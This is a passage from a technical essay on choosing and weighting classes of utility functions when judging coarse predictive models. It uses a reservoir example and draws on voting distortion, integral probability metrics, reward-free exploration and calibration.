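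| Arithmetic mean | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Geometric mean | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.28 |

The geometric mean has an unusual advantage: it doesn't need a common scale. Doubling one person's numbers multiplies every option's score by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. In the previous section, rescaling the irrigator's utility changed the authority's choice between a full reservoir and level 2. The geometric mean selects level 2 on either scale, because a full reservoir is worth 0 to the fisher. The reason for this independence is that

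$$\prod_u v_u^{\beta_u} = \min\Big\{ \sum_u \beta_u t_u v_u \;:\; t_u > 0,\ \prod_u t_u^{\beta_u} = 1 \Big\},$$

by the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. The numbers $t_u$ rescale the utilities, so the geometric mean is the lowest weighted average over all rescalings that balance out in this sense. It suits someone who can defend the weights but has no idea how to compare the scales.

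However, the geometric mean needs a meaningful zero for every utility. If the tolerance in the example rises from 0.40 to 1, the geometric means become 0.888 for A and 0.880 for B, so A wins. Adding 3 to the fisher's utility at every level would likewise make the authority fill the reservoir. In bargaining theory, the natural zero is what each person would get without an agreement. Maximizing the equally weighted geometric mean of the gains over that point gives John Nash's bargaining solution.

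### When the prior itself is uncertain

People often know some things about the weights but not others, in which case they can take the worst average over a set of priors. The choice between the two models then depends only on the largest weight the set allows for the third utility, and B wins if that weight is above 0.4. If the authority divides 90% of the weight equally among the three utilities and lets the other 10% fall anywhere, the largest weight is 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4 and the models tie. The minimax theorem still applies if the set is closed and convex, but the least favourable prior must come from the set.

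Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Distributional Utility Preference Robust Optimization Models in Multi-Attribute Decision Making*, illustrate the approach with a shopper whose taste varies. The first of two jackets is worth 0.9 in one mood and 0.4 in the other, and the second is worth 0.5 in both. The worst case over moods favours the second jacket. But if past purchases show that the first mood occurs at least half the time, the first jacket is the better choice, because it is worth at least 0.65 on average. The evidence can be rough, since the first jacket has the higher average whenever the first mood has a probability above 0.2.

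This approach can also handle inconsistent answers. If the shopper picks a different jacket on different days, no single utility fits both choices, and the methods described earlier for narrowing a set of utilities would rule out every utility. Hu and colleagues treat the answers as samples from a distribution of utilities, and use a confidence region around the estimated distribution as the set of priors. They recommend a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, because people rarely answer enough questions to give a large sample.

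### Voting, where only the rankings are known

Voting theorists have compared the two rules in detail. A ballot that ranks the options rules out some utilities but leaves many possible. In *Optimal social choice functions*, Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues (2015) ask which option to choose to maximise the sum of the voters' utilities. The *distortion* of a choice is the total utility of the best option divided by the expected total utility of the choice, in the worst case over all utilities that fit the ballots.

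Without normalisation, one voter might care enormously and the others hardly at all, and then no rule can guarantee a distortion below roughly the number of options, $m$. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) points out that choosing an option at random already achieves this, so worst-case distortion can't be used to separate good rules from bad ones. Boutilier and colleagues therefore assume that each voter's utilities are nonnegative and sum to 1.

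Suppose 100 residents rank four gate settings, half in the order a, b, c, d and half in the order b, c, d, a, and each resident's utilities sum to 1. If the authority chooses b, the first group may care only about a while the second is indifferent between all four. Total utility is then 62.5 for a and 12.5 for b, a ratio of 5. If the authority chooses a instead, b's total may be five times a's.

To calculate the average, suppose each voter's utility for each setting is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A voter's first choice is then worth 0.8 on average, the second 0.6, the third 0.4 and the last 0.2.

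| Choice | Distortion | Average total utility |
|---|---|---|
| Setting a | 5 | 50 |
| Setting b | 5 | 70 |
| Coin toss between a and b | 1.67 | 60 |

The coin toss has the lowest distortion of any lottery on these ballots, but b has the highest average utility. Boutilier and colleagues prove that when voters' utilities are independent draws from one distribution that treats all options alike, the average-case rule gives each position on a ballot points equal to the average utility of an option ranked there. For the uniform distribution, this rule is the *Borda count*, in which the points fall by equal steps. As in the previous section, the rule depends on the prior only through its mean.

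On some ballots, every lottery has a worst-case distortion of at least $\sqrt m/3$. The proof divides the voters into $\sqrt m$ equal groups with different favourites. Any lottery must give some favourite a probability of at most $1/\sqrt m$, and its supporters may be the only people who care about the result. A simple rule gets fairly close to this limit, with a distortion of at most $2\sqrt{m(\ln m+1)}$. Half the time it picks an option uniformly at random, and half the time it picks each option with probability proportional to its score, where each voter gives $1/k$ points to the option in $k$th place. That option can't be worth more than $1/k$ to the voter, because the options above it are worth at least as much and the voter's utilities add up to 1.

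These formulas give only loose limits for small elections. With four options, the lower limit is 0.67, although no distortion can be below 1. The upper limit is 6.2, although ignoring the ballots and choosing at random guarantees a distortion of at most 4. Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Aspects of Distortion*, therefore compute exact values. They prove that there is always a worst case in which each voter values their top $r$ options equally and the rest at 0, though $r$ can differ between voters. The utilities behind the distortions in the table have this form. Each voter has only $m$ candidate utilities of this form, so they can find the best lottery for given ballots with a much smaller linear program than the one in the 2015 study. For rules that choose each option with probability proportional to its points, they calculate the exact distortion with up to five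 options. The exact values are much better than the general formulas suggest, and different rules perform best.

Typical performance can be better still. Boutilier and colleagues found very low expected distortion for the Borda count and similar rules, on both simulated utilities and a real data set. Their theoretical average-case results assume that voters' utilities are independent draws from one distribution, which they concede is restrictive. *The Distortion of Binomial Voting Defies Expectation* (2023) studies the expected ratio when utilities are random. Its main result, according to *Beyond the worst case* (2023), is that binomial voting comes close to the best expected ratio for distributions on the interval from 0 to 1. This result is useful to someone who accepts averaging but doesn't know the prior.

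Better information about the strength of preferences also makes the worst case less severe. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) applies this idea to language models trained on comparisons made by people with different utilities. It assumes that people choose probabilistically, so how often someone picks one answer over another is evidence of how strongly they prefer it. With this evidence, which a single ranking doesn't provide, the paper obtains much less pessimistic bounds than the classic theory.

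Other researchers restrict the utilities instead. In *metric* voting, voters and candidates are points in an unknown space, and a voter's disutility from a candidate is the distance between them. Suppose there are two candidates, each the favourite of one voter. If we choose the first candidate, the second candidate's supporter may be at the same point as the second candidate, while the other voter is halfway between the candidates. The chosen candidate's total distance from the voters is then three times the other's. Choosing by coin toss reduces this ratio to 2 on average. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (2026) uses this kind of example to show that no deterministic rule can guarantee a ratio below 3 and no randomised rule can guarantee one below 2.

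Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah proved in 2020 that a deterministic rule can achieve a distortion of 3. For randomised rules, *Distortion of Metric Voting with Bounded Randomness* (2026) reports an earlier guarantee of 2.753, and *Improving Randomized Metric Distortion to 2.1441* (2026) has since reduced it to 2.1441. These guarantees don't depend on the number of candidates, whereas the earlier lower limit grows with $\sqrt m$. Few people think voters' preferences are literally distances, and *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* defends the guarantee mainly as a sign that a rule doesn't behave unreasonably.

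## How the size of the class weakens the bound

The previous section compared ways to combine errors across a given class of utilities, but somebody also has to decide how large that class should be. A larger class protects more people, including some whose values nobody has thought of. However, it also loosens the guarantee for people whom a smaller class already protected, takes more data to certify, and limits how much the coarse model can be simplified.

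### A looser guarantee for the same model

For the reservoir, we can start with utilities that are linear in the water level and add others step by step. The table gives the distance from the true distribution $P$ to the coarse model $Q$ and to the second coarse model, $Q' = (0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.2)$, which predicts the fisher's prospects exactly. Each class contains all the classes above it.

| Protected class | Distance to $Q$ | Distance to $Q'$ |
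|---|---|---|
| Straight lines with a slope of at most 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Utilities that only rise or only fall, with a slope of at most 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| All utilities with a slope of at most 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| All utilities with a range of at most 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The irrigator's utility is in all four classes and its error under $Q$ is always 0, but the guarantee loosens from 0 to 0.6, a fifth of the utility's range. In each of the last three rows, a different person's utility determines the distance to $Q$. In the second row it is the utility of another irrigator, $(0,1,2,2)$, whose crops can't use water above level 2. In the third it is the fisher's, and in the fourth it is that of someone with the fisher's preferences and three times as much at stake.

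The size of the class also changes which model looks better: $Q$ for the two smallest classes, neither for the third, and $Q'$ for the largest. The ranking changes because $Q$ puts probability 0.2 one level away from where it should be, while $Q'$ puts probability 0.1 two levels away. If the class limits the slope of the utility, the distance matters as much as the amount of misplaced probability, but if it limits only the range, the distance doesn't matter.

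An authority with a finished model can avoid much of this weakening by publishing several distances. Each person then uses the distance for the smallest class that contains their utility, so the irrigator gets a guarantee of 0 from $Q$ and the fisher gets 0.2. This doesn't help an authority that still has to choose between $Q$ and $Q'$, or an engineer who wants to train a model by minimising a single distance.

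Shrinking the class doesn't always tighten the bound. In the earlier irrigation example, if the authority learned that the right utility rises with diminishing returns, the second irrigator's utility would stay in the class and the distance to $Q$ would still be 0.1.

### Utilities just outside the class

A narrow class $F$ might miss the right utility $u$. As shown earlier, if some member of $F$ is within $\delta$ of $u$ everywhere, the error for $u$ is at most $d_F(P,Q) + 2\delta$. We can use this bound to decide whether a narrow class is worth the risk.

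Suppose an irrigator has slightly diminishing returns, with utility $(0, 1, 1.9, 2.7)$. No straight line passes through all four values, but the line $0.05 + 0.9x$ is within 0.05 of each. With the class of straight lines, the error is therefore at most $0 + 2 \times 0.05 = 0.1$. The class of all utilities with a slope of at most 1 gives a looser bound of 0.2, even though it contains the irrigator's utility and the class of straight lines does not. The actual error is 0.01.

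By the same arithmetic, the class of straight lines bounds $Q$'s error more tightly than the limited-slope class for any utility within 0.1 of a line, and more tightly than the range class for any utility within 0.3 of one. The fisher's utility is 0.5 from the nearest line, so the fisher needs one of the broader classes.

The factor of 2 allows for distributions that don't overlap at all. If we also know how much $P$ and $Q$ overlap, we can replace it with the sum of the absolute differences in probability:

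$$\big|\mathbb{E}_P[u] - \mathbb{E}_Q[u]\big| \le d_F(P,Q) + \delta \sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|.$$

The sum for the reservoir is 0.4. The bound for the irrigator with diminishing returns falls to 0.02, and the bound for the fisher falls to $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$, which equals the fisher's actual error.

An authority that relies on a margin of $\delta$ has in effect chosen a larger class, made up of the straight lines and every utility within $\delta$ of them. This is often better than expanding the class to all utilities of limited slope, because it adds the utilities that someone is most likely to have got slightly wrong. It suits an authority that knows people care about the water level but is unsure of the exact curve. It doesn't help if the authority has overlooked a whole kind of value, such as the features missing from the proxy in the earlier experiments on correlated proxies. If someone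 suspects such an omission, the authority needs to use a broad class or add the missing utility by name.

### How many samples it takes

We have defined the distances so far as if we knew $P$ exactly. In practice, an engineer estimates $P$ from past seasons or from runs of the detailed model. The larger the class, the more likely it is that some utility function in it will show a difference that comes only from random variation in the sample.

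Suppose all utilities run from 0 to 1, and the engineer wants 95% confidence that all the estimates of their expected values under $P$ are within 0.05 of the true values. Hoeffding's inequality limits how much the average of independent bounded numbers is likely to differ from its expected value. For $N$ utilities, it implies that $\ln(2N/0.05)/(2 \times 0.05^2)$ independent runs are enough.

| Utilities to protect | Runs that are enough |
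|---|---|
| One | 738 |
| A list of 1,000 | 2,120 |
| A list of 1,000,000 | 3,501 |
| Every utility on 4 outcomes | 1,293 |
| Every utility on 1,000 outcomes | about 139,000 |

A list can be very long without requiring many more runs, because the number of runs grows only with the logarithm of its length. For the last two rows, we need to check only the utilities whose values are all 0 or 1, since the error is linear in the utility and is therefore largest at one of these extremes. With $K$ outcomes there are $2^K$ of these utilities, and the logarithm of $2^K$ is proportional to $K$. Protecting every utility therefore adds few runs for a reservoir with four levels but many for a model with a thousand outcomes.

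The choice of class matters even more when outcomes are continuous, as they often are. Sriperumbudur and colleagues work out how quickly a distance estimated from $n$ samples of each distribution approaches the true distance. The table gives their rates without constants and logarithms. The rates for utilities with limited slope assume that the outcomes fill a bounded, convex, $d$-dimensional region.

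| Class | Estimation error shrinks as | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Unit ball of a bounded kernel | $n^{-1/2}$ | 4 times as much |
| Limited slope, $d = 1$ or $2$ | $n^{-1/2}$ | about 4 times as much |
| Limited slope, $d > 2$ | $n^{-1/d}$ | $2^d$ times as much |
| All bounded functions | need not shrink | possibly no amount |

In ten dimensions, halving the error for the limited-slope class takes about a thousand times as much data. In $d$ dimensions, the outcomes can be divided into about $(1/\varepsilon)^d$ small cells of width $\varepsilon$, and a function of limited slope can rise or fall by about $\varepsilon$ in each cell, mostly regardless of what it does elsewhere. The logarithm of the number of distinguishable functions therefore grows as $(1/\varepsilon)^d$. Sriperumbudur and colleagues note that their rates for this class may not be the best possible, but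 their simulations in 5 to 100 dimensions show slower convergence as the dimension increases.

When the class contains every function with values between −1 and 1, the obvious estimate of the distance from samples can fail completely. Two samples from continuous distributions almost never share a value, so some function in the class equals 1 at every point in the first sample and −1 at every point in the second. The estimated total variation is then 2, even if both samples came from the same distribution. Sriperumbudur and colleagues instead bound total variation from below using distances that can be estimated from samples. A lower bound can show that a coarse model is bad but can't certify a good one.

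The kernel distance is the easiest to estimate, and its rate of convergence doesn't depend on the dimension. But its class can leave out ordinary utilities. The popular Gaussian kernel, for instance, produces only infinitely smooth functions. If the water level is continuous and the fisher's utility has a sharp peak at level 2, no multiple of the kernel distance bounds the fisher's error for every pair of distributions. The fisher would have to use a smooth approximation and accept the extra $2\delta$ in the bound.

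### Exploring before anyone has named the reward

Research on reinforcement learning gives the clearest measurement of how much more data a larger class requires. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) studies a setting, called *reward-free* exploration, in which an agent explores an unknown environment without seeing any rewards. Afterwards, somebody specifies a reward function, and the agent has to use only the data it already has to find a policy whose value is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible. The guarantee covers any number of reward functions, even ones chosen after looking at earlier results.

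Li, Yan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Minimax-Optimal Reward-Agnostic Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that requiring good performance on every possible reward function can be overly conservative, because only a few rewards matter in many applications. They study *reward-agnostic* exploration, in which the agent still explores without rewards but has to do well only on a fixed list of them. The length of the list can be at most polynomial in the size of the problem.

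*Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) improves the results for both settings. Suppose there are $S$ states and $A$ actions, each episode lasts $H$ steps, and the reward at each step is between 0 and 1. The table shows how the number of episodes grows, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Rewards the agent must be ready for | Episodes |
|---|---|
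| One | $SAH^3/\epsilon^2$ |
| A list of polynomial length | $SAH^3/\epsilon^2 + S^2AH^4/\epsilon$ |
| Every reward | $S^2AH^3/\epsilon^2$ |

When $\epsilon$ is small enough, the first term dominates, and covering the list takes about as much data as covering a single reward. Covering every reward multiplies this term by the number of states. Ridel and Cohen prove that no algorithm can avoid the extra factor in the worst case, which confirms a conjecture by Li and colleagues. Earlier algorithms already achieved this rate, so it is optimal up to logarithmic factors.

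The size of the class matters here for the same reason it affects the sample sizes above. The agent needs to estimate the average value of the next state after each action. With one reward, it averages essentially one function over the $S$ possible next states, and the sampling error doesn't grow with $S$. With a list of rewards, the number of visits needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. If the reward could be anything, the function could be too, so the agent has to learn the whole distribution over next states. This takes about $S$ times as many visits to each state-action pair.

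In Jin and colleagues' hardest example, one action leads to many final states with almost equal probabilities. A reward specified later could favour any subset of these states, so the agent has to detect small differences in all the probabilities at once. Jin and colleagues then place many copies of this problem at the ends of a branching path. Ridel and Cohen let the probabilities change over time and let the agent wait before setting out, so it has to learn a separate set for each departure time. This adds a factor of $H$ that the earlier lower bound lacked.

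A short list reduces the data needed much less at ordinary levels of accuracy. With 1,000 states and 10 steps, an agent can earn at most 10 per episode. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1, the second term for the list is as large as all the data needed to cover every reward. The reduction grows as $\epsilon$ shrinks, but the list needs about as much data as one reward only when $\epsilon$ falls below roughly $1/(SH)$, or 0.0001. Ridel and Cohen acknowledge that a gap between the upper and lower bounds remains at low accuracy, so a better algorithm may exist. Their result is still a great improvement on the algorithm of Li and colleagues, for which the corresponding threshold with 10 actions is about $10^{-15}$.

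The list guarantee also requires someone to fix the list independently of the data. This is reasonable if a government has promised to choose between irrigation, building and fishing. It is less reasonable if people will study the data before deciding what they want, or if a designer keeps revising the reward until the agent behaves well. This kind of trial and error, which Jin and colleagues had in mind, requires the broader guarantee.

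Even the guarantee for every reward depends on how rewards are normalised. All these algorithms largely ignore states that no policy reaches often, because a reward of at most 1 in such a state hardly affects the expected total. They couldn't do this under variance normalisation, which magnifies rare outcomes.

### What a coarse model can leave out

A coarse model meant for only a few utilities can be very simple. To be exact for the irrigator and the builder, it needs to predict only the average water level. A model in which the reservoir always ends up empty or full, with equal probability, is exact for both, although the true probability that it ends up at one of those levels is only 0.2. For the fisher, this model predicts an expected utility of 0 instead of 0.4. To be exact for every utility, a model needs the right probability for every level.

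Limiting the slope is a compromise between protecting a few utilities and protecting all of them. Suppose the authority records the water level in centimetres and the engineer wants to round it to the nearest ten. Rounding moves the level by at most 5 centimetres, so it changes the expected value of any utility with a slope of at most 1 per metre by at most 0.05. Total variation protects every utility between 0 and 1, including one that equals 1 at multiples of ten centimetres and 0 elsewhere. If the true level is equally likely to end in any digit, the expected value of this utility is 0.1 under the true model and 1 under the rounded model. Few people would want to protect such a utility.

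*Value-aware model learning* applies this idea to reinforcement learning. An agent learns a model of its environment and uses the model to plan. Most methods fit the model by maximum likelihood, which makes the observed transitions as probable as possible and takes no account of what the agent values. According to Asadi, Cater and colleagues (2018), in *Equivalence Between Wasserstein and Value-Aware Loss for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Farahmand and colleagues proposed in 2017 to fit it to the needs of the planner instead. Let $T$ be the true distribution over next states after some action, $\hat T$ the model's prediction, and $v$ a function that gives the value of each state. The planner uses only the average of $v$, so the model should minimise

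$$\sup_{v \in F} \big| \mathbb{E}_T[v] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat T}[v] \big|^2,$$

where $F$ is a class of value functions. The supremum is needed because nobody knows the right value function until the planning is done. This loss is the square of an integral probability metric. If every state has the same value, any model at all has a loss of 0, whereas maximum likelihood could require many samples to fit details that make no difference.

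Asadi and colleagues show that a natural choice of $F$ leads back to a familiar distance. Suppose the reward changes by at most $K_R$ when the state moves by one unit of distance, and the distribution over next states moves by at most $K_T$ in Wasserstein distance. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, the slope of the value function is then at most

$$C = \frac{K_R}{1 - \gamma K_T}, \qquad \text{provided that } \gamma K_T < 1.$$

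If $F$ contains all functions with a slope of at most $C$, the loss equals the square of $C$ times the Wasserstein-1 distance, so minimising one minimises the other. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), still describes Wasserstein losses for models this way.

The condition on $\gamma K_T$ can fail even when nearby states drift apart slowly. With $K_R = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the slope limit is 10 if nearby states stay equally close on average ($K_T = 1$) and 100 if they drift apart by 10% at each step. If they drift apart by 12%, $\gamma K_T$ exceeds 1 and the theorem gives no limit. The Wasserstein distance may then be a poor guide to planning, because a tiny error in the next state can lead to a large difference in value.

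The equivalence also depends on using all functions of slope $C$, but any given reward produces far fewer value functions than this. A designer who knows the reward and minimises the Wasserstein distance therefore still uses part of the model's capacity on value functions that will never arise.

A designer can narrow the class by changing the distance between outcomes. Zhu and colleagues point out that this distance encodes which outcomes the designer regards as similar. Here too, the choice is a judgement about values. Suppose the water authority decides that levels 2 and 3 are nearly the same and sets the distance between them to 0.1 instead of 1. The Wasserstein distance between $P$ and $Q$ falls from 0.2 to 0.11. But the fisher's utility drops by 1 between those two levels, so its slope is now 10, and the fisher's guarantee loosens from 0.2 to 1.1.

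### Classes built around a decision

Recent work narrows the class of utility functions by starting from how the model will be used. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) compares several standards for simulators used to train agents.

- The most demanding standard requires the simulator to reproduce the probabilities of whole sequences of events under every policy. This protects every reward that depends on those events.
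- A weaker standard requires the value of every policy to be right for one known reward.
- The weakest requires only the value of the best policy to be right.

They illustrate the difference with a room in which a television shows random static. A simulator that omits the static is poor by the first standard but perfect by the second, because the static doesn't affect the reward. If the simulator can represent only so much detail, omitting the static leaves more capacity for details that do.

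Dann and colleagues reject the weakest standard because it gives the agent too little information. In a choice between several options with uncertain payoffs, it requires only the best option's value to be right, so the simulator could be badly wrong about all the others. They prefer the second standard and train the simulator against an adversary that looks for the policy whose value the simulator gets most wrong. In continuous control tasks, this reduced prediction error in strategically important regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2, and policies trained entirely in simulation came close to the best real performance.

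However, their main analysis treats the reward as known and fixed. The guarantee covers many policies but only one utility, so it doesn't help someone who cares about what is on the television. It suits a designer who is confident about the reward but worried that an agent might exploit flaws in the simulator.

Fang, Cheng and colleagues, in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes*, make a similar choice for decisions based on limited data. For example, a shop has to decide how much of each product to stock before it knows the demand. To be cautious, it could consider every distribution of demand within some distance of its records and choose the stock with the lowest worst-case expected loss. This worst case is guaranteed to bound the true expected loss only if the set of distributions contains the true one. With the Wasserstein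 distance and $d$ products, the radius needed for this shrinks as $N^{-1/\max(2,d)}$, where $N$ is the number of observations, so with 50 products it would hardly shrink as the shop collected more data.

Fang and colleagues therefore protect only the functions that the shop will average. Let $\ell(z,\xi)$ be the loss from decision $z$ when demand is $\xi$. Their class contains the function $\xi \mapsto \ell(z,\xi)$ for each feasible decision $z$. They also drop the absolute value, because a cautious shop needs protection only against expected losses above the recorded average. The set contains every distribution that meets a limit on the average squared size of demand and whose expected loss exceeds the recorded average by at most $\varepsilon$ for every feasible decision.

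The radius $\varepsilon$ now shrinks at a rate of about $N^{-1/2}$, whatever the number of products. The proof starts with a bound for one fixed decision and extends it to a fine grid of decisions. The radius still depends on the number of decision variables, but for well-behaved losses it grows only as roughly the square root of that number. Earlier researchers had also obtained the $N^{-1/2}$ rate with Wasserstein distances, but Fang and colleagues argue that those results depend on restrictive assumptions or problem-specific analysis. Their own approach also works with dependent data, outliers and missing outcomes.

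The class has to include every decision that the shop could have made, not only the one it ends up making. Fang and colleagues explain why. The shop uses the records to choose its decision, so it is likely to choose one whose recorded losses happened to be unusually low. A guarantee that holds for each decision fixed in advance may not hold for one chosen this way.

The bound shrinks more slowly when the shop wants the expected loss given today's weather and other circumstances, because few past days resemble today. It shrinks as $N^{-1/(c+2)}$, where $c$ is the number of circumstances the shop takes into account. With ten circumstances, halving the bound takes about 4,000 times as much data.

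A targeted class also requires the loss function to be known. If two groups want different things, the authority can include one set of functions for each, which should require little extra data by the logarithmic rule for lists. This fails when a group appears whose loss nobody has written down. An engineer who expects this would do better to keep a broader class, at least for the outcomes such a group might care about.

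### When protecting everyone costs almost nothing

A larger class weakens the bound in these examples, but not in every case. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) considers a forecaster who announces a probability of rain each morning. An agent whose utility the forecaster doesn't know then chooses the action that would be best if the forecast were right. The agent's *regret* after $T$ days is how much more utility it would have had by acting every day on the overall frequency of rain, which is known only in hindsight. The forecaster aims to keep regret low for every agent whose utility lies between −1 and 1.

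People often judge forecasts with a *proper scoring rule*, a penalty that a forecaster minimises on average by reporting the true probability. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the forecast and what happened (1 for rain and 0 for no rain). Each agent corresponds to its own scoring rule, where the penalty is minus the utility the agent gets by acting on the forecast, so choosing one scoring rule means protecting one kind of agent.

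Kleinberg and colleagues show that forecasts with a good Brier score can still leave some agents badly off. Suppose it rains on half the days, and the forecaster always announces 0% or 100% and is right 80% of the time. The average Brier score is 0.20, which beats the 0.25 from announcing 50% every day. An agent can bet on either outcome. A bet on rain wins 0.9 or loses 0.1, and a bet against rain wins 0.1 or loses 0.9. The agent earns an average of 0.3 per day by following the forecasts but would earn 0.4 by betting on rain every day.

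One remedy is *calibration*, which means that it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and likewise for every other forecast. Calibrated forecasts give every bounded agent low regret. But over $T$ days, the total calibration error in the worst case grows at least as fast as $T^{0.528}$, while a forecaster can keep regret for a single scoring rule to the order of $T^{1/2}$.

Kleinberg and colleagues define the *U-calibration error* as the largest regret of any agent with a bounded utility. Their algorithm keeps the expected error to order $\sqrt T$ over $T$ rounds. The bound therefore grows at the same rate whether the algorithm protects every such agent or only one, although the constant may be larger for every agent.

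With only two outcomes, Kleinberg and colleagues show that every bounded scoring rule is a combination of *V-shaped* rules, plus a term that doesn't affect regret. Each V-shaped rule corresponds to an agent who switches between two actions at some threshold, such as someone who takes an umbrella if the chance of rain is above 40%. The weights in the combination add up to at most 2, so no agent's regret is more than twice the largest regret of any threshold agent. Bounding regret for the whole class, to within a factor of 2, therefore only requires bounding it for threshold agents, who differ from each other in a single number.

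The forecaster can serve all the thresholds with a single random forecast. A standard learning algorithm called Hedge gives an agent low regret by choosing each action with a probability that rises exponentially with how well the action would have done so far. For an agent with threshold $v$, Hedge would leave the umbrella at home with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\big(-2\eta\,(t-1)(v - \bar x)\big)},$$

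where $\bar x$ is the past frequency of rain, $t$ is the day and $\eta = 1/\sqrt T$. This probability rises smoothly with $v$, so the forecaster can draw a forecast that is at or below $v$ with exactly this probability, for every $v$ between 0 and 1 at once. Each threshold agent who follows the forecast then behaves as if it were running Hedge for itself.

The number of outcomes explains why this case differs from reward-free exploration. With two outcomes, the error in any utility's expected value is the error in one probability times the difference between the utility's two values, so all utilities share the same estimation problem. With $K$ outcomes, Kleinberg and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee of order $K\sqrt T$, which limits each agent's expected regret but not the expected value of the largest regret. With four or more outcomes, they show that no family described by finitely many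 parameters can do what the V-shaped rules do for two outcomes. Good forecasts for each outcome separately aren't enough either. Luo, Senapati and Sharan showed in 2024 that the best possible rate for the weaker guarantee is $\sqrt{KT}$, so the bound still grows with the number of outcomes, but more slowly than the first result suggested.

Low regret of this kind is also a modest aim. A forecaster who knew the overall frequency of rain and announced it every day would give every agent zero regret without ever distinguishing a wet day from a dry one. A stricter standard, *swap regret*, measures how much better an agent could have done by consistently replacing one action with another, such as taking an umbrella on all the days when it went without. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if forecasts are badly calibrated, some bounded agent has high swap regret. They consider this standard most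 relevant when the forecasts concern someone who, unlike the weather, can respond strategically to the agent.

In 2024, Hu and Wu showed that even this stricter protection is achievable with little extra data for events with two outcomes. Their algorithm keeps the largest swap regret of any bounded agent to the order of $\sqrt T \log T$. This is below the limit for calibration error, which is possible because agents can have low swap regret without a small calibration error. For a coarse model with only a few outcomes, an authority may therefore be able to protect everyone with almost no extra data, and it has little reason to leave anyone out.

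## Who decides which utilities count as plausible

When a coarse model has many outcomes, protecting everyone's utility is hard, so somebody has to choose which utilities to protect. People often say to choose the plausible ones, but "plausible" has two meanings, and each calls for a different way of choosing.

### Likely to be right, or entitled to respect

A utility can be plausible because the evidence suggests it is the right one, or because the person who holds it is entitled to have it respected, even if no utility is the right one. Suppose the government announces that the dam will never serve fishing. If the engineer's list contains guesses about the government's choice, the fisher's utility should come off it. If the list instead covers the people to whom the authority owes an accurate forecast, the fisher's utility should stay, because the fisher still fishes and the model's estimate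 of the fisher's prospects is still off by half.

One would consult experts and collect data to find out which utility is likely to be right, but deciding whose utilities are entitled to respect requires a procedure that the people affected could accept as fair. Data are still needed to find out what a fisher wants, for example, but they cannot show whether the fisher's wants should count.

A vote can be used to find the right answer or to find out what most people want. Suppose one of two answers is right and each of 1,001 residents independently has a 51% chance of choosing it. The majority is then right about 74% of the time, so the losing side has some reason to change its mind. If each resident instead votes for what they want, the losing side learns only that more residents want the other option.

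Both ideas appear in work on *social choice ethics*, the view that an AI system should act on the combined values of society. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) distinguishes a "wise crowd" justification, that many people together get better results, from a procedural one, that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. The two conflict because judging which results are better requires a standard, and supporters of the procedural justification don't want designers to choose it. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Kevin Baum and Slavkovik make a related distinction between moral and social aggregation. They observe that researchers working on aligning AI with human values tend to use social aggregation to handle both moral uncertainty and the variety of people's values, often without saying so.

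Readers can't tell from the distance formula which meaning its author had in mind, because the same three functions could represent three hypotheses or three neighbours. The theory of moral uncertainty doesn't specify which moral theories belong on the list either. MacAskill and colleagues argue briefly that people should be at least somewhat unsure of their moral views, but otherwise set aside how confident anyone should be in each theory. An authority could avoid some confusion by publishing its reason for including each entry, since that reason determines what would justify removing the entry.

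### Four decisions behind a list

Baum argues that anyone who designs a social choice process has to decide whose values count (*standing*), how to find out what those values are (*measurement*), and how to combine them (*aggregation*). The designers can't leave these decisions to the process, because it can't begin until somebody has made them.

Someone who chooses a protected class of utilities can postpone deciding how to weight them, because the distance also covers every weighted average of the listed utilities. But somebody still has to decide whose values count, express those values as utility functions, set the functions' scale and bounds, and decide who may revise the list.

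Standing is the question of whose values count. Baum gives the example of a self-driving car that learns how fast to drive from its passengers, though its pollution affects everyone else too. One study found that a car's energy efficiency can vary by 13% depending on its programming. Giving standing to all humans would still leave hard cases. About a quarter of people are under 15, and most democracies don't let them vote. Future generations could vastly outnumber the living, and animals and perhaps some AI systems may also have a claim to standing.

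People don't have one consistent set of values to measure. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount the future, in which annual rates ranged from −6% to infinity. At −6%, a gain next year is worth about 1.06 times the same gain now, and at an infinite rate it is worth nothing. Some of the variation comes from how the rates are measured. Someone may drive fast but say in a survey that people should drive slowly, and either the behavior or the answer could reasonably be taken as their true view. A protected class helps here because it can include both utility functions. It can't help with beings who neither choose nor answer surveys, such as future residents, so somebody has to speak for them.

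*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) proposes asking people for values between 0 and 1 and averaging them. It concedes that adding different people's values has no rigorous basis, but defends giving everyone the same maximum and minimum as a fair way to resolve disagreements. Some people would reject any such limit. Baum points out that one person may hold that nobody should ever pollute beyond a certain level, and another that nobody should ever restrict how people drive. If each treats the matter as infinitely important, no finite multiple of the distance between models bounds the error for either of them. Whoever decides which utilities count must then either impose a limit that these people reject or leave them without a guarantee.

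The list of plausible utilities may need revision because people's values change and lists omit things. Whoever is allowed to revise it can undo all the other decisions, so this power deserves as much scrutiny as the original choice.

### What a place on the list is worth

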